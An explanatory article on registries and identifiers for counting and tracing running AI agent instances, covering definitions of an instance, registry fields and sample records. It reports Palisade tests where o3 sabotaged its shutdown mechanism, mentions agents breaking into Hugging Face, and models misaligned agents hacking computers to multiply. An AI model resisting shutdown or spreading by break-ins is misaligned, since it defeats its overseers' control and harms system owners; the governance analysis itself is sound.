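# Registries and unique identifiers for running AI agent instances

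## What an agent registry is and why someone would want to count agents

An agent registry is a record of running AI agents, with an entry and an identifier for each copy. Researchers have proposed parts of such a system since 2023, mainly so that a person harmed by an agent could find out who was behind it. Developers and regulators might also use the same records to find out how many agents are active at a given moment and what they could do together. This second use has received much less attention and needs far more complete records.

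Suppose Maria asks a travel company's assistant to arrange a week in Lisbon for six people. The assistant searches for flights, writes to hotels and pays deposits, and Maria checks its work only at the end. This assistant is an agent, an AI system that takes actions with little step-by-step human direction. It runs on a model, which is the trained network. The organisation that trained the model is the developer. The travel company is the deployer, because it runs the assistant for its customers. One firm can be both. Maria is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts.

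Thousands of other customers may be using the same assistant that evening, all on the same model. Each has a separate instance, meaning one running copy with its own user and interaction history, though the boundaries of an instance are harder to define than this suggests. Maria's instance now starts four helpers, one to watch fares and three to write to hotels. Her instance is their parent, and the helpers and anything they start are its descendants. Five instances are now working on her request, though she has probably noticed only one. If she had run the software on her own computer instead of through a travel company, it would have been a self-run agent, with no deployer to keep a record.

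*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses aviation's existing system as a comparison. An aircraft's tail number is an identifier, a unique string that refers to one aircraft, not its type. The maintenance file and the list of past incidents are attributes, the information linked to the identifier. Some attributes apply to a single aircraft and others to every aircraft of its type. Likewise, a complaint may concern one agent instance, while the developer's safety tests cover all of them. A tail number proves little by itself, since anyone could copy it. An agent therefore needs a credential, a cryptographic proof that the identifier it presents is its own. The registry is the set of files, and the registry keeper is the body that maintains them and answers queries.

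In the software industry, "registry" often means a system that helps programs find agents, learn what they can do and check their identity. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five such systems, including the MCP Registry, A2A Agent Cards and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. Several of them resemble a telephone directory more than an aircraft register. A card that describes a hotel-booking agent looks the same whether one copy is running or fifty thousand.

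### Tracing and counting

People trace an agent after it has done something, for example when someone has lost a deposit or received a fraudulent call and wants to know who is responsible. People can also count agents when there has been no incident, to find out how many copies are acting now and what combined powers they have.

A registry can work well for tracing agents and still fail at counting them, though proposals tend to treat the two as one job because both need identifiers. Tracing works entry by entry, so if half of all agents register, an investigator can still follow every case that involves a registered agent. A total drawn from the same records would be half the true number, and nothing in the records would show the error. Shared identifiers also cause miscounts. If Maria's five instances all present the same identifier, any hotel can trace any of them to Maria, but the registry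 would count them as one agent.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a legal article, draws a related distinction between "thin" and "thick" identification. It opens with a householder who taps "Yes" to a faster internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the agents used a defence contractor's network. Thin identification would tie each action to a human, much as banks must know their customers. Thick identification would distinguish the agents from one another, so that a legal penalty could fall on the right one. Counting falls between the two. It requires somebody to say where one agent stops and the next begins, but it does not require agents with stable goals of their own, which are the article's focus.

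### How the proposal developed

In a 2023 OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues suggested giving each agent instance a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, with information about its principal. They argued that this would deter crime, because a criminal is less likely to run a scam through an agent if the victim can trace it back to them. They thought identification should stay optional in many settings, but that banks and other high-stakes services could require it. Their discussion of shutting agents down comes closer to a case for counting them. A deployer or data-centre operator that may have to stop a harmful agent quickly needs to know roughly what agent jobs it is running, and a sudden influx of jobs from unknown accounts could trigger an automatic halt, like the circuit breaker on a stock exchange.

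*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, January 2024) discusses identifiers alongside two other measures, live monitoring and activity logs. It also adds the agent card, a file that accompanies the identifier and can list the agent's tools, permissions and goals and the people responsible for it. The paper contains the clearest early hints of counting agents. It suggests that governments could use identifiers to compile summary statistics on how much agents operate in high-risk settings. It also notes that vast numbers of agents doing the same thing might bring down a server or a market, even if any one of them would do no harm. The paper does not work out how anyone would produce a total.

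*IDs for AI Systems* followed in June 2024 and contains most of the definitions above. It proposed an identifier in two parts, one for the system and one for the instance, with links between parents and descendants. In one of its hypothetical cases, an agent starts many helpers that make scam calls, and the police follow the links from a caller back to the original agent and its user. In another, several online services report the same malfunctioning agent to its deployer, who shuts it down. In both cases, the identifiers are used after something has already gone wrong. Chan and colleagues conceded that the police might have caught the scammer anyway, though more slowly, and they recommended only limited experimentation.

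In January 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the parts of the proposal more carefully than earlier work in the same line. It distinguished identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company, from certification, which vouches for the agent's properties, and both of these from the agent ID, which carries the results. It compared agent instances to the running programs on a computer, each of which has its own process number. It left whether there should be a registry of certain agent IDs as an open research question, so for its first year or so the proposal included IDs but no firm plan for a registry.

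Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing shortly after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, describe a third-party registry in which an agent would register, tie itself to a principal and receive an identifier. Like a licence plate, the identifier would reveal little by itself, but someone with a reason could ask the registry about it. They separately propose aggregate reporting through a "model deployment card" that companies might publish each quarter. Its suggested contents include token use and escape attempts, but not the number of agents running. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a legal design from November 2026, also focuses on tracing. It would tie each registered agent to an identified legal person, so that the record shows both which agent acted and who is answerable.

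### The argument for a total

A hypothetical example shows why someone would want to count agents. A deployer allows each copy of a purchasing agent to spend up to 500 dollars without human approval. If 10,000 copies are running and all of them buy the same worthless product because of a misleading web page, they could spend up to 5 million dollars in total without human approval.

10,000 copies × 500 dollars = 5,000,000 dollars

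No copy exceeded its limit, so a payment company that checks purchases one at a time would have no reason to block any of them. Tracing is of limited help because, if the copies act for 10,000 different customers, even a perfect tracing system would identify 10,000 customers, each responsible for at most 500 dollars.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026) mention in *Ecology of AI Agents* that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem, the Navier–Stokes question. Individuals also run several at a time. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the heaviest one per cent of users inside the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June 2026. That is equivalent to at least two and a half agents running around the clock per person, so counting users would not show how many agents are running.

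Adding up many small permissions is familiar in finance. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can combine data across their accounts and brokers. Chan and colleagues cite this as a precedent in *Visibility into AI Agents*. It covers only part of the problem, because the CFTC combines the accounts of one trader, while the purchasing agents may belong to people who have never heard of each other.

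A group's money grows in proportion to the number of agents in it, but its other powers may not. Crawley and Tanaka model a population of misaligned agents (agents pursuing goals nobody intended) that break into computers to run more agents. In each round, the population loses a fraction μ of its members. Break-ins succeed with probability p, and a successful one adds κ new agents per existing member, so the population grows when κp is greater than μ. If the agents work alone, p doesn't depend on the population's size, but if they pool their efforts, p rises with it. If μ is 0.1 and κ is 0.5, the population grows only when p exceeds 0.2. Ten agents that together succeed one time in ten will then die out, while a thousand that succeed three times in ten will multiply, even though each agent is no more capable.

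Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't claim that it predicts real numbers. It assumes that there are always more computers to break into, and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one, which seems doubtful. Agents that break into computers also wouldn't sign a register. But the model does support developers knowing the size of their own deployments. Crawley and Tanaka want larger populations introduced gradually, under controlled conditions, with tests at each size. Other papers raise similar concerns. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general capability may first appear in groups of weaker agents with complementary skills, in which case tests of one agent at a time would miss it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, includes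 collective capabilities that no principal approved in its list of failures for deployers to consider.

Copies of one model may also share a fault, because they run on the same trained network. An input that fools one will often fool the others, and Shavit and colleagues point to evidence that hostile prompts carry over even between different models with similar training. Suppose each of the 10,000 purchasing agents in the earlier example has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 100 agents fail each day, and the number rarely leaves the range from 70 to 130. If a single flaw in the model causes every failure, all 10,000 fail together on about one day in 100 and none fail on the others. The average number of failures is the same, but the worst day costs around 65,000 dollars in the first case and 5 million in the second. Shavit and colleagues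 give the example of a lender whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1 per cent of the time. A few staff can cover for occasional failures, but not for every copy failing at once.

Real deployments fall in between, because instances of one model differ in their instructions, tools and history. The number of copies of a model is best treated as the maximum number that could fail at once because of a flaw in it.

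People outside the companies have to guess how many agents are running today. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gave an estimate of around 7 million, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. This is an estimate of how much human work the hardware could support, not how many copies were running. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the tools that developers publish for agents, and the number of tools rose from around 5,000 to 177,000 in a year. That increase is good evidence of growth, but very little evidence of how many agents are using the tools.

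### The case that tracing is enough

Many people would say it is enough to trace each agent to whoever is responsible for it, without counting agents. Arbel and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who sees the key question as how to divide rights and duties among human beings when machines cause injuries. On this view, a person or company is responsible for every agent, and if it reliably pays for the harm, it has a strong reason to watch how many copies it runs. The regulator then needs only the responsible party's name and address. Counting agents would add cost and surveillance but provide little useful information, since three million instances answering questions about parcel deliveries matter less than forty with authority to move money between banks. A simple count would also ignore how long agents last, although Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to work for both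 an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds and one that lasts 20 years.

Arbel and colleagues reply that people cannot fully control what their agents do, so the law must act on agents directly. That is a reason to tell agents apart, but it does not show whether counting them is useful. The purchasing example is a better answer to Balkin's view. Liability may well be enough if one company runs all 10,000 copies and can pay for the damage. But if the copies act for thousands of separate principals, none of them sees the total or has any reason to limit it, and each lawsuit afterwards covers only a small loss.

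The complaint about simple headcounts is harder to answer and seems mostly right. A useful count would have to group instances by model, to show which could fail together, and by what each is permitted to do. That would require more information about every agent than a simple headcount does.

Anyone building a registry to count agents must first decide what counts as one agent, since every later number depends on it. They must then choose what to record about each agent and who may read it, and find a way to give each agent an identifier that no other agent can use. Next, they must work out from the entries how many instances are active at one moment, as opposed to how many started over a day or a month. The remaining decisions concern people and institutions more than software: who keeps the registry, how to get deployers and users to register, and how to find unregistered agents.

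## Deciding what counts as one agent

An aviation authority can issue one tail number per aircraft because each aircraft is a single object that nobody can quickly duplicate. Running software has no such natural unit. An operator can copy an agent in the middle of a task, split its work among helpers, merge several agents into one, pause an agent for a month, or end it after a few milliseconds. Each time, somebody has to decide whether the number of agents rose, fell or stayed the same.

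Until recently, copying a working agent was slow. Many coding agents work in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that contains their files and running programs. According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), Docker, a common tool for building sandboxes, cannot clone a running sandbox. The operator must stop the sandbox, save its files and start again, which loses whatever the programs held in memory. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) removed most of this delay. It made up to 64 copies of a live sandbox at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each, and could return a sandbox to an earlier state in 1.86 milliseconds on average.

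This speed suits agents that search for a solution by trying many at once. Suppose an agent repairing a program branches into 64 copies, each copy tries a different repair, and the operator keeps the best one and deletes the rest within a minute. A log of copies would show 64 agents, but the programmer who asked for the repair would say there was one. The copies also share memory. Only about 12 per cent of a sandbox's memory changes from one step to the next, so Dong and colleagues' system duplicates only the changes. The model runs outside the sandboxes and serves all 64 copies.

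Counting machines doesn't help either, because one conversation can move between many chips and one chip can serve many conversations. Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask which part of a language-model system might have a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses four candidates: the model, the physical instance (a piece of hardware running the model), the virtual instance (the model running one conversation, on whatever hardware) and the thread (a conversation that continues even if the product switches models midway). It favours the virtual instance, while the philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the thread. Both reject the physical instance. A registry keeper has to choose among much the same units, but doesn't have to decide whether any of them has a mind.

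### A context window and a user

Chan and colleagues define an instance as a context window plus an initial user. The context window is the text a model can consider at one time, including its instructions and the conversation so far, so an instance is roughly one chat session. They drew the boundary here because two sessions affect each other only if they exchange messages or act on the same thing, such as a bank account. If one of Maria's helpers has fallen for a fraudulent hotel site, a hotel has reason to distrust what that helper writes next, but no particular reason to distrust another customer's helper.

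The short definition leaves out memory. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, no single context window contains its full history. In an appendix, Chan and colleagues therefore define an instance more generally. It begins when someone loads a system for a user, and it consists of that user and the whole history of interaction since. The user can be a person, a group or another program. By this definition, Maria's four helpers are separate instances, because her assistant is the user of each.

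The appendix also covers branches and merges. In a branch, two instances share a past and then diverge, and Chan and colleagues count two. In a merge, software combines two instances into a new one that can draw on both histories. The originals can keep running, so the count is three. Two instances on the same chip may also not be fully separate, because a programming error or a shortcut in the arithmetic could let one interfere with the other.

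Chan and colleagues concede that the definition is partly a matter of choice. If instance C starts as a copy of instance A, one can date C from the moment of copying or treat all of A's earlier history as part of C. The choice doesn't affect tracing as long as C's record links back to A, because an investigator gets the same information either way. But it does affect how many instances count as active an hour before the copying, which is one if C starts at the copying and two if C includes A's history.

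### When a new identifier is due

In the same paper, Chan and colleagues suggest tentative rules for five situations. They wrote the rules for tracing, so the effect of each one on a total count has to be worked out separately.

Each new session gets a new identifier, which the deployer can assign automatically when a user presses the "new chat" button. But some new instances form without the deployer seeing them. A user might write a program that sends questions to two of the deployer's instances and combines their answers. The deployer would see those two instances but miss the third, which makes the decisions.

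A reloaded session keeps its old identifier because its past incidents and context still help explain its behaviour. A deployer could instead issue a new identifier linked to the old one. Keeping the old identifier gives an accurate count of instances only if nobody loads the same saved state twice. If a user opens a saved session on a phone and a laptop and gives each a different task, two instances are running under one identifier.

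When a user regenerates an answer, the second answer starts a new branch, and each branch gets its own identifier with a link to their common ancestor. This makes sense because the user can continue both conversations, and they may turn out differently. But it also fills the registry with identifiers for unused branches. A user who asks for three more versions of an answer and continues with the last has created four branches and is using only one.

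A composite of several instances gets a new identifier linked to those of its parts. Chan and colleagues imagine software that has two users' instances debate a question and returns the result to both users. The composite counts as a third instance, and all three may stay active if the users go back to their own sessions afterwards.

A fine-tuned model, meaning one trained further on new data, counts as a new system because the extra training can change how every copy behaves. It gets a new system identifier that links to the original's.

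Users can get around most of these rules. For example, a user can reload an instance by pasting an old conversation into a new session. This bypasses the deployer's reload function, so nothing links the new instance to the old one. A deployer could look for similar text across a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps appropriate only when the stakes are high.

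### What the two halves of an identifier count

Chan and colleagues write their two-part identifier as `system_identifier:instance_identifier`, so Maria's assistant might be `travel-3:8842`. The number of different system identifiers in a registry is the number of systems in use, and the number of different instance identifiers under each one is the number of registered instances of that system.

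Chan and colleagues use "system" for a model together with the software that runs it, so a count of instances by system is not a count by model. Suppose three companies build products on one model, with 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 instances. Grouping the instances by system identifier gives three separate groups, the largest with 5,000 members, but a flaw in the model could affect all 10,000. To recognize that shared risk, the registry keeper must also know which model each system uses and which other models are fine-tuned versions of it.

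Chan and colleagues say that the system identifier should change when the underlying model does. Under that rule, a product that sends easy questions to one model and hard ones to another would alternate between two identifiers within a single conversation. A registry keeper could avoid this by keeping the instance part of the identifier fixed and listing each model the instance uses.

The identifier also doesn't name the principal, so that information has to come from an attribute. Legal scholars disagree about whether it is enough on its own.

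### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues want thin identity, which ties an action to a human, for familiar reasons such as suing a careless user, enforcing a licence or finding a fraudster. They also expect people to hide behind agents, since starting another instance is far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company. Thick identity requires that agents can be told apart and that each has a stable and coherent set of goals.

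Arbel and colleagues' main argument for thick identity is an analogy with employment. If a Walmart employee murders several people, they argue, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart. The company may have had no way to foresee the attack, while the employee could have chosen not to commit it. A principal who uses an AI agent is in a similar position because checking every decision would cancel the benefit of delegating. The principal may also be abroad, bankrupt or dead. Arbel and colleagues argue that penalizing the agent itself could still work, because an agent that pursues a goal will tend to change its behavior if the penalty makes that goal harder to reach, whether or not the agent is conscious.

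A penalty only works if it falls on the right unit. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But suppose instead that both twins are content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then happily confess to Betty's crimes and take the punishment while Betty keeps committing them, so the law must treat the twins as one agent and punish both. Both cases involve two bodies, so the right number of agents depends on what the twins want.

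Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, which examined whether models would let themselves be shut down, as evidence that this applies to AI. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted did so more often after reading that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models act as though the survival of their copies matters. The evidence is weak because the warning also makes the shutdown sound more serious, which might be enough to change the behaviour.

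The opposing view is that thin identity is enough. Besides Balkin, who would divide rights and duties among humans only, Arbel and colleagues discuss two other versions. Maarten Herbosch argued in 2025 that agents were still limited and needed constant human consultation, which weakened the case for giving them legal status. Arbel and colleagues reply that this already feels dated, and the length of the tasks agents now complete alone supports them. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that existing technical and commercial systems already constrain agents a good deal, and that responsibility should stay with people and the firms that deploy them. Progress in agents has weakened this argument less because it doesn't depend on agents being weak.

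Thin identity also has a large practical advantage, because an official can check a name and address but nobody can reliably check a goal. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that counting agents is hard partly because two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, and researchers can't yet read those goals from a model's internal workings. The Walmart analogy is weaker here too, because an employee is still around to face trial, whereas an instance may have existed for only twenty minutes.

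*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, proposes a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AI systems, whose assets a court could seize. The post argues that thick identity would emerge inside such companies, because an agent in charge of valuable assets has reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Outsiders would check a company's digital key and wouldn't need to know how many agents were behind it. So even the scholars who make the case for thick identity don't expect a registrar to determine it. A registry can record who is responsible and which instance acted, and leave investigators to work out the agents' goals.

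### Counting the home network

Arbel and colleagues' story of a householder who wants faster internet, set in 2030, is a good exercise in counting agents. The assistant, a version of Claude, starts seventeen copies of itself, which makes eighteen. Some of them consult a network analysis service built on GPT-7. A cluster of small, open-source Qwen agents examines the router and nearby access points, and also consults MeshBoost, a network mapping service that has its own agents. Alexa coordinates the work in the house. At some point, an agent that identifies itself as a particular build of Claude approves one of the proposed routes, and afterwards nobody claims it.

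| Unit | Total | Reason for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | 1 to 4 | The householder is one. The analysis service, MeshBoost and the unclaimed Claude may each have acted for somebody else. |
| Model | 3 to 5 | Claude, GPT-7 and Qwen make three. Alexa runs on a custom version of Claude, and the story doesn't give MeshBoost's model. |
| Instance | 25 or more | There are 18 Claudes, one Alexa, and at least two agents each from GPT-7, Qwen and MeshBoost. The unclaimed Claude may be another. |
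| Shared goal | 1 to 25 or more | All of them may have been working towards a faster connection, or each may have been pursuing only its own subtask. |

The FBI needs the first total because it is looking for a person to question. Claude's developer would start from the second total and ask how many instances share a model, since a flaw in Claude could have affected all eighteen copies and perhaps Alexa too. The owner of the contractor's network would care most about the third total, because every instance could have been trying passwords.

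Counting agents by shared goal gives the least stable total. Arbel and colleagues also describe a version in which a criminal has tampered with one GPT-7 instance, which starts fifteen Qwens and sets a trap for an innocent Claude. This version involves at least two goals, one of them criminal, though the householder's records might look much the same as before. The Qwens in the original story had shut down months before the FBI arrived, so nobody could question or test them to find out which version was true.

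### Choosing between units

Counts of agents differ widely on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The site reported 1.5 million registered agents. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected its posts and comments for eight months and found 184,909 agents that had written anything. That count omits agents that only read or voted, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 1.3 million. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 and then fell to less than a tenth of that. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, reported that the site's exposed database listed only 17,000 human owners, or 88 registered agents for each.

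The number of principals is the number of people or organisations that could be held to account, so it is the right unit for tracing and liability. How easily someone can inflate it depends on how strictly the registry checks identity. Moltbook relied on accounts on the social network X. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined 18,651 owner accounts and found that 30.9 per cent had no followers, which suggests that people had created many of them just for Moltbook. Plenty of real people also have no followers, so the share of fake owners may be lower. A count of principals also misses growth in the number of agents, because a person who goes from one agent to a thousand is still one principal.

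A deployed product is a model with a particular set of instructions and tools. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish this configured agent from the running process, and note that one configuration can run as thousands of processes at once. The product is a sensible unit for safety tests and recalls, because a test result or a known defect applies to every copy. However, a count of products doesn't show how many processes are running, and it is easy to inflate, since changing a few lines of instructions creates a new product. Of Moltbook's first 22,020 agents, 31 per cent belonged to groups whose names differed only by a number or a common ending such as "bot". The largest group had 167 agents. Many of these agents were probably near-copies of a single product, though the site counted each one separately.

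The number of instances comes closest to what people usually mean by the number of agents, and a running count needs it. But as *DeltaBox* shows, an operator can create dozens of instances in a fraction of a second, so a firm that wanted to look busy could report almost any figure. A firm can lower the count just as easily. Maria's assistant could write to the hotels and watch the fares itself, one task after another, instead of starting four helpers. The work would take longer, but it would involve one instance instead of five. A regulatory limit on the number of instances would give deployers a reason to reorganise their agents in this way.

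A cryptographic key, the secret behind an agent's credential, is attractive as a unit because a computer can check it automatically. It suits access control, since a service can block a stolen key without knowing anything else about the agent. But counting keys can overstate or understate the number of agents. Wiz found that anyone could register millions of Moltbook agents with a simple loop, each with its own key. According to Fortune (2026), Wiz researcher Gal Nagli told readers that the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared keys, which makes many agents look like one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* adds that whoever obtains an agent's key can act as that agent. Tying keys to physical chips would make extra keys more expensive,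 but several agents could still share a chip.

The last candidate is the pool of authority or computing power that a group of agents draws on. Counting by pool measures what the agents can do together, however many there are, so it suits a regulator who wants to limit total harm. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, shows how this could work. A copy of a saved agent gets a new identity, but its budget comes out of its parent's. If an agent with $500 makes ten copies, the eleven together still have $500.

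It would not be enough to require that each agent pass on only part of its own authority, a common principle that Otsuka and colleagues describe. An agent with a 500-dollar limit could follow this rule and still give seventeen copies a limit of 100 dollars each, for a total of 1,700 dollars.

17 copies × 100 dollars = 1,700 dollars

Each copy has less authority than its parent, but together the copies can spend more than three times as much as the parent can. They must therefore draw on a shared balance that falls with each purchase.

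Some powers, such as permission to email hotels, aren't drawn from a balance. Seventeen copies can each hold that permission in full and send seventeen times as many messages. Computing power is a better measure here, because every message uses some and chips are harder to fake than keys. It is still a rough measure, because the hardware that runs one large model could run many small ones. Operators can also hide the size of a pool by spreading it over several accounts or using their own machines.

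Each unit is easy to manipulate in a different way, so a registry would do better to record several. It would be most useful to have one entry per instance, listing its principal, product, model, key and budget. The registry keeper could then count entries by any of these, but could not work out the number of instances from a count of principals alone. Comparing the totals also exposes errors. Moltbook's count of 1.5 million agents was less impressive once Wiz compared it with the number of owners, and two instances using one key at the same time would show that their operator is sharing it.

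In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose a combined record of this kind to catch impostors and swapped models. It contains a fingerprint of the model, a profile of the agent's behaviour, a key and a link to a responsible human. They don't rely on any one of the four alone because they assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost. To count agents, the record would also need an instance identifier, because every copy of a model has the same fingerprint.

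Requiring five fields for each of 64 copies that disappear within a minute would create too much paperwork. A registry could instead require an entry only when a copy first gains the power to affect something outside its sandbox, for example by making a payment or contacting a person. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted in these settings. The 63 copies whose repairs are discarded would then never need an entry. But 10,000 agents working on a mathematical problem inside a company's own computers might not appear in the registry either, and the record of computing power may be the only entry that gives any idea of how many there are.

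## What the registry must record, and who may read it

When an agent gains the power to act outside its sandbox, the registry keeper can open an entry and must then decide what to record in it. Somebody has to supply each piece of information and keep it correct, and much of it reveals something about the principal. The registry should therefore include a field only if it answers a question that an investigator or regulator is likely to ask.

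### Deriving the fields

An investigator starts from an action, such as a fraudulent order, and needs to find out which agent took it. Arbel and colleagues treat this as the first question to settle before anyone can be held accountable. The record needs an identifier for this purpose, and tracing also requires the principal the agent was acting for, the deployer running it and a contact who can stop it. The contact needs its own field because a company's registered address is little use at three in the morning, when its agent is flooding a website with orders. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues add that several people may share responsibility, such as the employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its actions and the company that employs the user, so the record may need room for more than one name.

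To count the instances active now, a regulator needs each one's start time and end time or, if nobody has reported an end, the last time it was known to be running. The exact model version shows which instances could fail together, and the parent's identifier shows which ones belong to the same job. To work out what a group could do, the regulator needs the limits on each instance's money, access and computing power. Permissions also expire, and *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, describes a permission as what the agent may do, how much and until when.

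The last sign of life is probably the least familiar of these fields. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from October, describes one way to collect it. An agent registers with a server and declares how often it will report, with an interval of 1 to 300 seconds. It then sends a short signal at each interval and a final message when it shuts down. A crashed agent cannot report its own crash, so the server marks an agent as unreachable if its signals stop. Each message can also show whether it came from the agent, a supervisor, a human operator or some other source, which matters because an agent under an attacker's control may keep reporting that all is well.

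The draft is less helpful for counting very brief agents. Some last for only one request, so Gosmar and colleagues recommend that the hosting platform report for them, using the identifier of the longer-lasting "logical" agent they serve, which means fifty brief instances could appear as one. The protocol also covers a single deployment, and its sample registration message has no field for a principal, a model or a parent.

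### What the published lists leave out

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that deployers attach three attributes to an identifier: a system card describing the system and its test results, a database of incidents involving the system, and the identifiers of the instance's parents and descendants. The parent and descendant identifiers are useful for counting instances, and the system half of the identifier gives some indication of the model. Chan and colleagues mention that the identifier could include the start time, but leave it out for simplicity. The three attributes don't include an end time, the time the instance was last known to be running, or any limit on what it may do.

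The "agent profile" that Hadfield and colleagues reported from an August 2026 workshop has four parts. A bill of materials lists the models behind the agent, the tests they have undergone and the agent's provider. The profile also identifies the principal and records the authorisation, meaning what the agent may do and who approved it. Further fields, such as a short description of the agent's goal, depend on the setting.

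This profile is stronger on responsibility and permissions, but it has no standard field for a start time, an end time or a parent. Hadfield and colleagues say that an ID system should track agents' genealogy, so a parent field would fit their aims. The fourth part could hold one. The authorisation could include a spending limit, though they don't ask for one or for a limit on computing power.

Either list could support an investigation, but neither could show how many agents are running. An entry from March would look the same in November whether the agent was still working or had stopped after ten minutes. Company registries can have the same gap. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes one on Amazon's cloud that records each agent's model, tools, owner, deployment path and test scores. The scores determine whether the company approves an agent, and they can later lead to its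 demotion. A manager could use this registry to see which agents are fit to run, but not how many copies are running.

### A sample record

Suppose a dental clinic called Northgate uses a purchasing agent from a company called Restocka. The agent may spend up to 500 dollars. On the morning of 1 December it starts two helpers, one to compare prices and one to place orders. At 09:10 the registry might contain these entries:

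| Field | Purchasing agent | Price helper | Order helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `buyer-4:7001` | `search-2:7002` | `buyer-4:7003` |
| Key | Key A | Key B | Key C |
| Principal | Northgate Dental | Northgate Dental | Northgate Dental |
| Deployer | Restocka | Restocka | Restocka |
| Contact | Restocka's 24-hour desk | Same | Same |
| Model version | Large model, build 12 | Small model, build 3 | Large model, build 12 |
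| Parent | None | `buyer-4:7001` | `buyer-4:7001` |
| Started | 09:00:00 | 09:00:40 | 09:01:05 |
| Ended | Still open | 09:06:12 | Still open |
| Last sign of life | 09:09:50 | 09:06:10 | 09:09:55 |
| Money | 500 dollars in total | None | Up to 300 of the parent's 500 dollars |
| Access | Clinic's stock list | Supplier websites, reading only | Ordering from three suppliers |
| Computing power | 2 chip-hours a day | Shares the parent's allowance | Shares the parent's allowance |
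| Permission expires | 1 December, 18:00 | Same | Same |

Three instances have started and two are active. The group can spend only 500 dollars, because the order helper's 300 dollars come out of the parent's balance. A registry keeper can avoid wrongly adding the limits up to 800 dollars only if the entry gives the source of the money.

Each field also needs someone to supply it and, ideally, someone else to check it:

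| Field | Who supplies it | Who could check it | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier and key | The registry keeper issues the identifier, and the agent's software creates the key | Anyone who receives the credential | Somebody copies or steals the key |
| Principal | The deployer, from the customer's account | An identity service or company register | The business closes or the account changes hands |
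| Deployer and contact | The deployer | The registry keeper, by calling | Staff leave and nobody answers |
| Model version | The deployer | The developer, if it serves the model | The deployer switches models |
| Parent | The software that starts the helper | The deployer, from its logs | The link stays true, but the parent may end first |
| Start time | The deployer | The cloud company | It doesn't, if it was right at first |
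| End time and last sign of life | The agent, its host or the registry keeper | The cloud company | The agent crashes, or a signal gets lost |
| Money | The principal | The payment company | The balance falls with each purchase |
| Access | The principal and deployer | The services that the agent uses | Somebody grants or withdraws a permission |
| Computing power | The deployer | The cloud company | The deployer buys more or moves elsewhere |
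| Expiry | The principal | Any service that sees the permission | The principal cancels early |

Restocka supplies most of the record and has some reason to make it flattering. The most useful checks come from companies with their own records, but each can verify only part of what Restocka supplies. A payment company, for example, knows what the agent has spent but not which model it runs on.

An outside check can also fail. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

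### How entries go out of date

Registry fields go out of date at very different speeds. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model's identity is stable until somebody retrains the model, while delegated authority lasts only as long as the principal's grant. Developers can neglect to update even slow-changing fields. Chan and colleagues found that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the original system card.

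*TessIndex* (2026) describes a registry in which an agent's owner, address, capabilities and policies may all change, so entries need renewal and can expire. Changes of ownership are a particular difficulty in ERC-8004, the blockchain-based registry that *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines. Each agent there is a token that its owner can transfer to someone else. A separate public file describes the agent, and after a sale it could still describe the previous owner's arrangements.

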